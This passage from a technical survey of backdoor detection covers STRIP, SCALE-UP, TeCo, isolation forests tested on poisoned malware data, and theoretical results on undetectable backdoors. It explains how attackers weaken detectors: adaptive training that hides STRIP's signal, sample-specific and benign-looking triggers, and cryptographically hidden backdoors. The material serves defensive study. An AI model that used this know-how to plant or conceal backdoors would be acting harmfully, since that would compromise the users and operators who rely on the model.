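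A miss is harmless if the trigger fails to change the label. In a test on spoken digits, STRIP missed 5.30% of triggered recordings, but only 3.55% after the researchers excluded those on which the trigger had failed.

### Most alarms are false when triggers are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low, as in a search of the training data. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and STRIP misses 1% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows the results for a million inputs.

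| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99, or about 1%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The perfect results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB don't show whether STRIP can reach such a rate. Gao and colleagues obtained a false positive rate of 0% by setting the threshold at the lowest score among the 2,000 clean images, so none of those images could fall below it. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a million inputs would produce about 1,500 false alarms along with the 100 triggered inputs.

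The harm false alarms do depends on how the system responds to them. They are a bigger problem for a car that brakes each time STRIP flags a traffic sign than for a system that sends flagged images to a second classifier, which can tolerate many of them.

### Triggers that weaken the signal

STRIP's signal depends on two conditions: the trigger must still work after blending, and it must work on whatever content the blend adds.

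STRIP can detect faint triggers, even though blending fades the trigger along with the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues tested a small pattern at transparencies from 50% to 90%. At 90%, where the pattern was almost invisible, STRIP missed only 0.10% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It separated clean and triggered images less clearly when the trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole image at 70% transparency. The lowest clean score was 0.0035 bits and the highest triggered score was 0.0024, a gap of about a thousandth of a bit. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues found STRIP much weaker against a blended trigger than against a BadNets patch.

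Source-specific triggers don't meet the second condition. In the CIFAR-10 test with seven source classes, the scores of clean and triggered images were still distributed visibly differently, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender would need triggered samples to use this difference. The test may also have been easier for STRIP than one with a single source class, because about seven in ten random blends would have added an image from a source class, compared with only about one in ten.

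Sample-specific triggers are even harder to detect, because a pattern designed for one image may have no effect once another image is laid over it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *SCALE-UP* that STRIP did no better than chance against one sample-specific trigger and one image-warping trigger.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also remove the entropy difference. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in which blended images had similar entropy whether or not they contained the trigger, so STRIP could no longer separate the two groups. The trigger alone still worked on 99.95% of images. However, the scores of clean images were always above 3 bits, near the maximum of 3.32, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who looked at these scores while setting the threshold would have reason to distrust the model. A subtler version of the attack might leave the clean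 scores looking more ordinary.

### Text, audio and tables

Blending works only if the sum of two inputs is still a meaningful input. This is true of audio, where two recordings added together sound like two people speaking at once. Words can't be added, so STRIP-ViTA, the extended version of the method, makes 100 copies of the incoming text and replaces a random 70% of the words in each with the most distinctive words of a randomly drawn clean text.

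Replacement, unlike blending, can delete the trigger. A one-word trigger would survive in only 30% of the copies. The main tests used longer triggers, with seven words scattered through a 100-word film review and ten through a 150-word consumer complaint. On average, two of the seven words survive, and more than nine in ten copies keep at least one. Detection therefore depends on the model responding to part of the trigger. This may be why Gao and colleagues found that STRIP-ViTA missed fewer triggered texts as they lengthened the trigger from one word to 15, although longer triggers also tended to produce stronger backdoors.

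The table gives the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed. The film model had only two classes, positive and negative, so a random clean review often belonged to the same class as the incoming one and did little to change the prediction. The researchers therefore also tried drawing words only from reviews of the opposite class.

| Task | Missed at a 3% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
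|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words from either class | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Film reviews, words from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, network on raw sound | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Spoken digits, network on spectrograms | 5.45% | 7.80% |

The paper's summary gives an average miss rate of 1.1% for text at a false positive rate of 3%. This matches the average of the better film result and the better complaints result. Including the recurrent network raises the average to 1.9%. In most of the text tests, the miss rate rose steeply when the false positive rate was lowered from 3% to 1%, and the base-rate example requires a false positive rate far below 1%.

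STRIP-ViTA was tested on images, text and sound, but not on tables. The closest equivalent of word replacement would be overwriting some of a record's fields with values from other records. Averaging two records is less promising, because a value halfway between two network port numbers is meaningless. Replacement could again delete the trigger. A trigger that needs two fields, like one in the network-traffic tests of Høyheim and colleagues, would survive in 9% of copies if 70% of the fields were replaced. Replacing 30% of the fields would preserve it in 49% of copies, but would also disturb clean records less.

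### The cost of extra queries

The clean images that STRIP blends in can come from a different task. In the extended tests, STRIP still separated all clean images from triggered ones when it blended traffic signs into CIFAR-10 images, or the reverse. But the defender needs clean inputs from the model's own task to set the threshold.

Most of STRIP's added computation comes from the N extra predictions it makes for each input. The defender can keep N small by starting low and raising it until the spread of the clean scores stops changing much. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough, and the check took only 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original prediction, because the processor handled the ten images as a batch. The film-review model needed 20 copies and took about four times as long as usual. With ten blends, a customer who pays per query would pay for eleven queries instead of one.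 For language models, *SpecGuard* (2026) avoids the extra predictions by reusing checks that a common method of speeding up text generation already performs.

### Replacing blending with other disturbances

SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum brightness. Its score is the share of these five images that keep the original label, and a high share is suspicious. This works for a white patch trigger because brightening turns most of a photograph white but leaves the patch unchanged. Guo and colleagues found that predictions for triggered images also remained stable with warping and sample-specific triggers, which don't use such a patch.

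They offer a theorem to explain this, but it covers only a simplified model in which poisoned samples become as numerous as clean ones. Practical attacks poison far less of the data, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from experiments.

SCALE-UP needs only predicted labels, and its simplest form needs no clean data. It made prediction about 5% slower in a test that processed the scaled images together. But with five scaled images the score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the defender can't adjust the false positive rate finely. Clean images of some classes also keep their labels when brightened, which gives them high scores. A second version corrects for this by using a small set of clean images from each class, 100 in the experiments, to estimate the normal scores for that class.

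A backdoor that stops working on brightened images removes this signal. When Guo and colleagues built such a model, SCALE-UP ranked triggered images as slightly less suspicious than clean ones. But the backdoor had become fragile, and a little random noise in the input greatly reduced its success rate.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes TeCo, which looks for uneven stability instead of high stability. TeCo applies 15 common image corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the lowest level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if it never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

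With five corruptions, for example, a clean image might lose its label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of 0.5. A trigger might withstand three of the corruptions completely but fail at the lowest level of the other two, giving levels of 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Liu and colleagues suspect that the unevenness arises because the model learns the ordinary task and the backdoor task together.

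They tested TeCo on seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs, and report that it ranked triggered images above clean ones more reliably than the competing methods. Like the simplest form of SCALE-UP, it needs only predicted labels and no clean data. But without clean inputs, a defender can't tell how many false alarms a given threshold will produce. TeCo also needs up to 75 extra predictions per image.

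*IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies the parameters of selected batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through a network, and leaves the input unchanged. The model's confidence in its original prediction then tends to change for clean images and stay nearly constant for triggered ones. An algorithm chooses how many layers to amplify. The researchers report good results against 13 attacks. However, the defender needs to alter the model's parameters, so the method can't run through an ordinary prediction service.

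Some defences remove the trigger instead of rejecting the input. Februus removes a suspicious region and fills the gap with plausible content, according to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), divides an image into regions and purifies those it identifies as parts of a trigger. It only needs to query the model, and requires no clean samples or knowledge of the trigger.

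### Guaranteeing a false positive rate

STRIP's threshold is an estimate, and the true false positive rate may be higher than the defender intended. In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Xian and colleagues developed a procedure that limits this risk for any detector that gives each input a score. It requires n clean samples, a maximum acceptable false positive rate α, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. If higher scores are more suspicious, the defender sets the threshold so that the share of clean samples scoring at or below it is

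1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The square root is a safety margin for the difference between the sample and the population of clean inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the detector will then flag at most a fraction α of future clean inputs. This guarantee requires the clean samples and future clean inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. It no longer applies if a new camera or a change in the weather alters the incoming images.

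The margin also has to be smaller than α. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean samples by default. With that many samples and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the procedure can't guarantee a rate of 1%. Guaranteeing 1% would take more than 18,000 samples, and guaranteeing 0.01%, the rate in the base-rate example, would take more than 184 million.

The formula is much more conservative than necessary at such low rates, because its margin covers every possible threshold at once. A defender could use the highest of the 1,000 clean scores as the threshold. If the true false positive rate were above 0.3%, the chance that all 1,000 samples scored at or below that threshold would be less than 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The defender can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.3%. By the same argument, lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean samples, a large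 but feasible number.

We can't tell from either argument how many triggered inputs the detector will catch. A detector that flagged 1% of all inputs at random would also have a false positive rate of 1%. Xian and colleagues point out that no one can guarantee a true positive rate without assumptions about the triggered inputs, whose distribution the defender doesn't know. They derive the best possible detector for one simple case, in which clean data follow a normal distribution, the classifier is linear, and the trigger adds the same vector of known length to every input. There, the finished model determines the trigger uniquely, so the defender could calculate it and compare how likely an input is with and without the trigger.

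For real networks, they replace this calculation with the distance between an input's representation and the average of the clean samples, adjusted for the clean samples' spread in each direction. This resembles the whitening step in SPECTRE, but the defender can estimate the spread from clean data alone. The measured false positive rates agreed with the theoretical limit for all ten image attacks. Computing the score requires access to the network's representations, so a defender who can only query the model would have to apply the guarantee to a different score, such as STRIP's.

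## Isolation forests and the 2021 comparison on malware data

An isolation forest looks for training samples that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) for anomaly detection in general, reasoning that anomalies are few and different. In a 2021 test on malware data, the isolation forest found every poisoned file in four of six runs but missed nearly all of them in the other two. Spectral signatures and HDBSCAN often did no better than discarding files at random.

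### Random splits and path lengths

The algorithm builds many random trees and measures how quickly each one separates a point from the others.

1. Draw a random subsample of the data.
2. Choose a feature at random, then choose a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the subsample.
3. Send the points at or below the split value down one branch and the rest down the other.
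4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch until it holds a single point or only identical points, or until the tree reaches a height limit.
5. Build more trees in the same way, each from a new subsample.
6. Pass every point in the dataset through every tree and count the splits it meets between the root and a leaf. This count is its path length, h.

*Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that the inventors of isolation forests used subsamples of 256 points. Weka's *IsolationForest*, which builds 100 trees, has the same default. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) gives the height limit as the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up, so a tree of 256 points stops after eight levels. If several points are still together in a leaf, the algorithm adds an estimate of the splits needed to separate them.

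Points with many close neighbors take more random splits to isolate. In an illustration from the 2008 paper, reproduced in University of Bucharest lecture slides, a normal point took 12 splits and an anomaly took four.

Path lengths also grow with the size of the subsample, so the algorithm divides by a typical value. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, give this value for n points as

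c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n,

where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. It is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, which has the same structure as an isolation tree. The anomaly score of a point x is then

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)),

where E[h(x)] is the point's average path length over all the trees. For 256 points, c is about 10.2. A point with an average path of 10.2 therefore scores 0.5, and a point with an average path of 5 scores about 0.71. The score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter.

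The method takes little compute because it builds its trees from a small part of the data. With the default settings, 100 trees use at most 25,600 points, however large the dataset is. The remaining points only have to pass through the finished trees.

### How similar anomalies hide one another

An isolation forest can miss anomalies that are similar to one another, an effect called masking. One split may separate the whole group from the normal data, but the tree then needs more splits to separate its members from one another. These extra splits lengthen the members' paths, which makes them look more like normal points.

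Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula for the average path length when the data have one feature and the trees use every point without a height limit. If x₁ to xₙ are the points in increasing order, then

E[h(xᵢ)] = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 2, …, i,
plus Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over j = i + 1, …, n.

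Each term corresponds to one gap between neighbouring points and gives the probability that a split in that gap adds a step to the path of xᵢ. This happens when the first split between xᵢ and the far side of the gap falls inside the gap.

We can apply the formula to the eight points from the HDBSCAN example, where A to D are ordinary clean samples, E to G are poisoned, and H is clean but unusual.

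| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 25 |
| Average path length | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Anomaly score | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The clean point H has the highest score. F is poisoned but has the lowest score because it sits between two other poisoned points, E and G. Without them, F's average path would fall from 4.3 to 2.5, and only H would be easier to isolate. HDBSCAN, by contrast, had picked out E, F and G as a cluster.

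Zheng and colleagues also worked out how far a group of anomalies at the edge of the data must lie from the normal points before the forest ranks all of them as more anomalous than the normal points. The required gap grows with the square of the number of anomalies, so a group twice as large has to be about four times as far away. A single anomaly between two groups of normal points is harder to find than one at the edge, because the tree has to cut on both sides of it.

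These results cover only one feature, and Zheng and colleagues found that the formula fails even in a simple case with two. But Pelletier's *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about masking. As the sample grows, an isolation forest fails to detect dense clusters of anomalies, though a few scattered anomalies in the training data have little effect on it.

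### Why small subsamples help

Poisoned samples share a trigger and may well form a dense cluster, which could make them harder for an isolation forest to detect. Small subsamples reduce this problem. If 2% of a class is poisoned, a subsample of 256 contains about five poisoned samples on average, even if the full class contains thousands.

Suppose a tree needs three splits on average to separate the poisoned group from the clean samples. This number depends mainly on the group's distance from them and much less on its size. Separating one of the group's m points from the rest then takes roughly c(m) more splits. The table shows the resulting scores for subsamples of 256.

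| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned samples in the subsample | Average path of a poisoned sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 5.6 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 13 | 7.4 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 26 | 8.7 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 51 | 10.0 | 0.51 |

Subsampling clearly raises the score at the lowest poisoning rate. If each tree used a whole class of 300,000 samples with 6,000 of them poisoned, the same calculation would give a score of 0.57 instead of 0.69. But at a rate of 20%, the subsample contains so many poisoned samples that they look almost as normal as the average point.

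An isolation forest should therefore work best when poison is rare. Spectral signatures and k-means have the opposite problem.

### The test on malware classifiers

The comparison comes from *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, which Severi, Meyer, Coull and Oprea presented at USENIX Security in 2021. They used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program with about 2,300 features. Its training set has 300,000 files labelled benign and 300,000 labelled malicious.

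The researchers poisoned 6,000 benign files, or 1% of the training set and 2% of the benign class. The labels were correct because, in this setting, independent antivirus engines assign them and the attacker cannot control them. The backdoor makes the classifier accept malware that carries the trigger.

The 2021 comparison covered two classifiers, a LightGBM model made of decision trees and a neural network called EmberNN, each with three triggers. Two of the triggers were conspicuous, and the third resembled ordinary benign files. The comparison left out Neural Cleanse, which compares labels with one another and so needs more than two classes.

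The defender in this test has the poisoned training data and a small set of clean labelled files, and knows that the trigger uses features important to the classifier. All three filters therefore ran on only the 32 most important features.

| Filter | Settings | Files it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Top singular vector of the benign files | The 15% with the highest outlier scores |
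| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size of 3,000 files, or 1% of the benign class; at least 600 files to form a dense region | Files drawn from each cluster with a probability related to its silhouette score |
| Isolation forest | Default parameters | Files it classifies as anomalies |

The paper describes the 600 files as 0.5% of the benign data, but 0.5% of 300,000 is 1,500. It also doesn't give the isolation forest's default settings, which were probably 100 trees and subsamples of 256. The number of files the forest discarded varied from run to run, which suggests that it used a fixed score threshold rather than discarding a fixed share of the data.

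The spectral filter discarded 45,000 files. The usual rule is to discard 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker poisoned, which would have been 9,000 here.

### Results compared with random removal

A filter that discards many files will catch some poisoned files by chance. Since 2% of the benign class was poisoned, removing files at random would catch about one poisoned file for every 50 discarded. The table shows how many of the 6,000 poisoned files each filter caught, with the number expected from random removal in brackets.

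| Classifier | Trigger | Isolation forest | Spectral signatures | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | First conspicuous trigger | 6,000 (224) | 962 (900) | 3,825 (2,045) |
| LightGBM | Second conspicuous trigger | 6,000 (230) | 961 (900) | 3,372 (1,869) |
| LightGBM | Resembles benign files | 204 (179) | 328 (900) | 1,607 (2,306) |
| Neural network | First conspicuous trigger | 6,000 (290) | 906 (900) | 3,075 (2,752) |
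| Neural network | Second conspicuous trigger | 6,000 (307) | 906 (900) | 2,499 (2,509) |
| Neural network | Resembles benign files | 175 (266) | 904 (900) | 1,610 (2,408) |

Against the conspicuous triggers, the isolation forest caught about 20 to 27 times as many poisoned files as random removal would have. It caught either most of the poisoned files or few of them, probably because they share the trigger's values, so they take similar paths through the trees, get similar scores, and mostly fall on the same side of the threshold.

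The spectral filter did no better than chance in most runs. Random removal would usually catch between about 845 and 955 files. Three of the six results are within a few files of 900, two are slightly above the range, and one, 328, is far below it.

HDBSCAN's better counts partly reflect how much it discarded, which was between 31% and 46% of the benign class. On LightGBM, it caught almost twice as much poison as chance would predict for the conspicuous triggers, but on the neural network it did little or no better than chance.

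For the trigger that resembles benign files, both HDBSCAN results and the isolation forest's result on the neural network are well below chance. This is probably because the trigger gives poisoned files values that are common among benign ones, so they look more ordinary than the average benign file. A filter that discards unusual files then removes clean files and keeps the poisoned ones.

The next table shows how many files the filters discarded and how well the retrained classifiers recognised malware with the trigger. The columns on discarded files omit the spectral filter because it removed 45,000 files, give or take one, in every run.

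| Classifier | Trigger | Discarded by isolation forest | Discarded by HDBSCAN | Malware recognised after isolation forest | After spectral signatures | After HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | First conspicuous trigger | 11,184 | 102,251 | 99.17% | 71.19% | 74.22% |
| LightGBM | Second conspicuous trigger | 11,480 | 93,430 | 99.21% | 66.77% | 70.55% |
| LightGBM | Resembles benign files | 8,927 | 115,282 | 83.68% | 79.31% | 84.27% |
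| Neural network | First conspicuous trigger | 14,512 | 137,597 | 99.99% | 64.08% | 35.08% |
| Neural network | Second conspicuous trigger | 15,362 | 125,460 | 99.99% | 86.31% | 58.54% |
| Neural network | Resembles benign files | 13,289 | 120,401 | 80.30% | 96.89% | 89.50% |

Before filtering, LightGBM recognised 59.35%, 55.80% and 83.20% of the malware carrying each of the three triggers, respectively. The isolation forest therefore removed almost all of the backdoor for the two conspicuous triggers and made hardly any difference for the third.

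Filtering with HDBSCAN made one attack more successful. The neural network recognised 40.99% of the malware with the first trigger before filtering and 35.08% after. HDBSCAN removed about half of the poisoned files but also nearly half of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the benign class fell only from 2.0% to 1.8%.

The neural network's recognition rates also seem to depend on more than the amount of poison removed. After spectral filtering, the rate rose from 40.99% to 64.08% for the first trigger and from 84.57% to 96.89% for the third, even though the filter had removed no more poison than random removal would have and left the poisoned share unchanged. Training the same network twice may produce backdoors of different strength. The counts of poisoned files are therefore better evidence about the filters than the recognition rates are.

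### How many clean files the isolation forest lost

The paper reports the discarded files as "Goodware Removed" and doesn't say whether this count includes the poisoned files, which are also benign programs. The spectral results suggest that it does. The spectral filter discards a fixed 15% of the class, and the count stayed at 45,000 whether the filter caught 328 poisoned files or 962. If the column counted only clean files, the number should have fallen when the filter caught more poisoned ones.

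On this reading, the isolation forest discarded between 5,184 and 9,362 clean files in its four successful runs, a false positive rate of 1.8% to 3.2%. Between 39% and 54% of all the files it discarded were poisoned. If the column excludes poisoned files, the false positive rate was about 4% to 5%, and 28% to 35% of the discarded files were poisoned. In either case, the isolation forest was far more precise than the other two filters.

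A loss of a few per cent may still matter to a security company. An isolation forest discards unusual files, such as custom software that few people use, and Severi, Meyer and colleagues describe this variety as particularly hard to cover in a training set. A classifier trained on fewer examples of unusual benign software might block more of it. The comparison doesn't report how the filters affected accuracy on clean files, so the size of this effect is unknown.

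### The dependence on feature selection

The isolation forest worked only on the 32 selected features. When Severi, Meyer and colleagues ran it on all the features of the Windows files, it found about 1% of the poisoned samples.

Random splits explain much of this. Suppose a trigger changes ten features, all among the 32 that the defender selects. Each split then has a 31% chance of using one of them, and a path of eight splits has a 95% chance of using at least one. With 2,300 features, the chance for the same path is only 3.4%. Most trees would then separate the files by features unrelated to the trigger, and on those features the poisoned files look like ordinary benign programs.

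The researchers found similar results on two other datasets when they used all the features. The forest caught none of the poison in Drebin, a collection of Android apps with more than 545,000 features, and 12.5% in Contagio, a collection of PDF files with 135 features. The share it caught falls as the number of features rises, but we can't attribute these failures to the number of features alone. The poison in Drebin and Contagio used the kind of trigger that resembles benign data, and the forest had also missed that kind of trigger on the 32 selected features of the Windows files. We also can't compare these results with chance, because the paper doesn't give the number of files discarded.

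*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, concludes that searching raw inputs for outliers works only in simple domains with few dimensions. The results fit this conclusion, because selecting features creates such a domain.

But the defender has to select the right features. Like the later defence based on OPTICS, the 2021 test assumes that the trigger uses important ones. Severi and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a trigger could mix important and unimportant features. They expect this to make the attack less effective, but also to make the poisoned samples less likely to cluster in the selected features.

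### Dense, separable or shifted

The three filters search the same data for different things.

| Detector | What it expects of poisoned samples | Where this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | They lie close together, with sparser space around them | The poison is scattered, or clean data form similar clusters |
| Isolation forest | A few random splits separate them from the rest | The poison is common or lies among clean samples, or most features are irrelevant |
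| Spectral signatures | Their mean differs from the clean mean along the direction in which the class varies most | The poison is rare, or clean samples vary more in another direction |

The first two expectations can both hold, even though points in a dense group are hard to isolate from one another, because the two algorithms use different amounts of data. Severi, Meyer and colleagues hoped that the isolation forest would flag the poisoned files because they resemble one another while benign files vary widely. HDBSCAN ran on the whole benign class and could find a dense region of 6,000 files. An isolation forest tree built from 256 files contains only about five of those 6,000, and five similar files in an otherwise empty region are easy to separate.

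So the isolation forest's success and HDBSCAN's failure don't show that the poisoned files were scattered rather than densely grouped. HDBSCAN may well have put them in their own cluster. The rule applied after clustering removed files from each cluster with a certain probability, so it could have left many poisoned files in the training set even if the clustering was perfect. It also discarded tens of thousands of clean files. The test therefore measures only one way of using HDBSCAN, and a rule that kept or removed whole clusters might have done better.

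Severi and colleagues tried such a rule in their 2024 paper, using the density-based algorithm OPTICS instead of HDBSCAN. They tested it on a tenth of EMBER with the same kind of trigger that had defeated the isolation forest. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 3.9% to 49.0% of triggered malware, depending on the poisoning rate. After they discarded the clusters on which the model's loss had fallen most sharply, it succeeded on 1.4% to 1.8%. Poison that is hard to isolate can therefore still be detected as a cluster if the defender has a good way to judge clusters.

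Spectral signatures did poorly partly because poison at a rate of 2% adds little variance, so the top singular vector tends to reflect variation among the clean files. Malware features also come in different units, such as bytes and counts, and without rescaling, that vector may follow the feature with the largest values. An isolation forest isn't affected by these differences in scale, because it chooses features at random and picks each split from within the feature's own range.

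The test also applied the spectral filter to input features, whereas Tran and colleagues had applied it to a trained network's representations. LightGBM has no such representations, but EmberNN does, and the comparison used the 32 input features for both. Severi and colleagues later concluded that spectral and clustering defences are ineffective for malware classifiers when applied outside the model's representation space. The 2021 results support that conclusion, but the test did not compare the three filters inside that space.

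### Isolation forests beyond raw features

An isolation forest can run on representations as easily as on raw features, but published tests of this on backdoored networks seem scarce. Abbasi and colleagues describe traces that a backdoor leaves in representations, such as a cluster of poisoned samples or a consistent direction. The detectors they cover that search the training data mostly look for these patterns. Neither pattern requires individual samples to be easy to isolate.

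The results could be better or worse. Training amplifies the trigger, which should move the poisoned group farther from the clean samples and shorten its paths. But a representation can have thousands of dimensions, and if only a few respond to the trigger, random splits will rarely use those dimensions. The defender would probably have to reduce the number of dimensions first, as CCA-UD and activation clustering do. A high poisoning rate can also cause masking. In CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000 make up about 9% of it, or about 23 images in a subsample of 256, which is enough for masking to become a problem.

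Cao and colleagues describe Deep Isolation Forest, which combines isolation forests with neural networks that have random weights. These networks can reveal anomalies that no split on a single raw feature would separate. However, they have not learned the backdoor, so they are not especially likely to amplify the trigger.

Other variants change how the forest divides the data. Standard splits use one feature at a time, and Cao and colleagues note that this can hide anomalies that line up with a normal cluster along one of the axes. *Extended Isolation Forest* cuts at random angles, so one split can combine several features. This could help if a trigger appears as an unusual combination of values that are each common on their own.

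Cao and colleagues also distinguish between point anomalies, which stand out individually, and group anomalies, which stand out only as a set. Isolation forests look for point anomalies, but poisoned samples that resemble benign data may be unusual only as a group. The survey describes the Isolation Distributional Kernel, a method for finding group anomalies that measures how similar sets of points are to one another. To use it on training data, a defender would first have to group the data, again with something like clustering.

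## What theory says about the limits of detection (2022 to 2024)

Each of the five detectors relies on a particular trace of the backdoor and fails when that trace is missing. Several theoretical papers suggest that whether a better detector could avoid this problem depends largely on what the attacker controls. An attacker who trains the model can, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hide a backdoor from every efficient test. An attacker who can only alter the training data has less freedom, and how well they can hide a backdoor remains an open theoretical question.

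### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns a model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any input slightly so that the model gives a different output.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if the backdoored model is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. Any test that runs in practical (formally, polynomial) time is then almost equally likely to raise an alarm for either model. As the security parameter n grows, the difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n.

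The paper proves this for a defender who can only query the model (black-box) and, for a much narrower range of models, for one who can inspect everything (white-box).

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender sees | The model's outputs for inputs of the defender's choice | The whole network, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Which models | Any classifier, from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights, using cosine or ReLU activations |
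| What the attacker does | Alters the finished model | Trains honestly on the given data, but tampers with the random numbers |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine), or the planted clique problem is (ReLU) |
| What no efficient test can do | Find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

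Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the black-box theorem's assumption that they exist is mild. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights look normal on inspection.

The white-box theorem gives that guarantee for an unusual kind of network, in which training fits only the output layer and leaves the random hidden weights unchanged. Ordinary deep learning adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

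Later work has extended the theorem but not closed this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern networks but gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which remains an open problem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a backdoor that no test can detect, even with unlimited computing power. It also points out that, in the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor.

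The white-box attacker uses clean training data, so spectral signatures, HDBSCAN and isolation forests have no poisoned samples to find. Neural Cleanse would fail against the black-box construction even though it has access to the weights, because no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor. STRIP, by contrast, receives the triggered input when the attacker uses it, and neither theorem directly rules out detection at that point. But the definition doesn't require the trigger to keep working after STRIP blends in another image, so STRIP may have no signal to measure.

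A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which cancels the effect of an attacker's small changes to the input if the correct outputs vary smoothly. The defender must know roughly how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare larger ones. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably reduce or remove some backdoors using only queries to the model. These methods rely on the correct labels having certain properties, such as being nearly a linear function of the input. The attacker can't change these properties by choosing a different model, but many tasks may not have them.

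### Triggers that are also ordinary features

Searching the training data raises a different problem, because a trigger can also occur in honest data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. A dataset collected without any attack could look much the same if it included photographs of cats wearing hats.

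An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes the label "deer" more likely. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

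The previous argument rests on examples, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setup, an attacker may replace a share of the training data with samples from another distribution, and the detector must decide whether this has happened. If there are infinitely many possible samples, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even for a detector that is given the full training set and the exact clean distribution, which is more information than any of the five detectors has.

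When the number of possible samples is finite, detection requires a sufficiently large training set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so 256³⁰⁷² images are possible. If the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by up to 10% and the defender accepts a 25% error rate, the formula gives a required training set size of about 3,700 digits.

The theorem doesn't show that detection fails in practice. It covers the worst case for each detector separately, and it allows clean data that looks nothing like photographs. It also doesn't require the poisoned samples to plant a working backdoor. Pichler and colleagues conclude only that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attack, stated or unstated.

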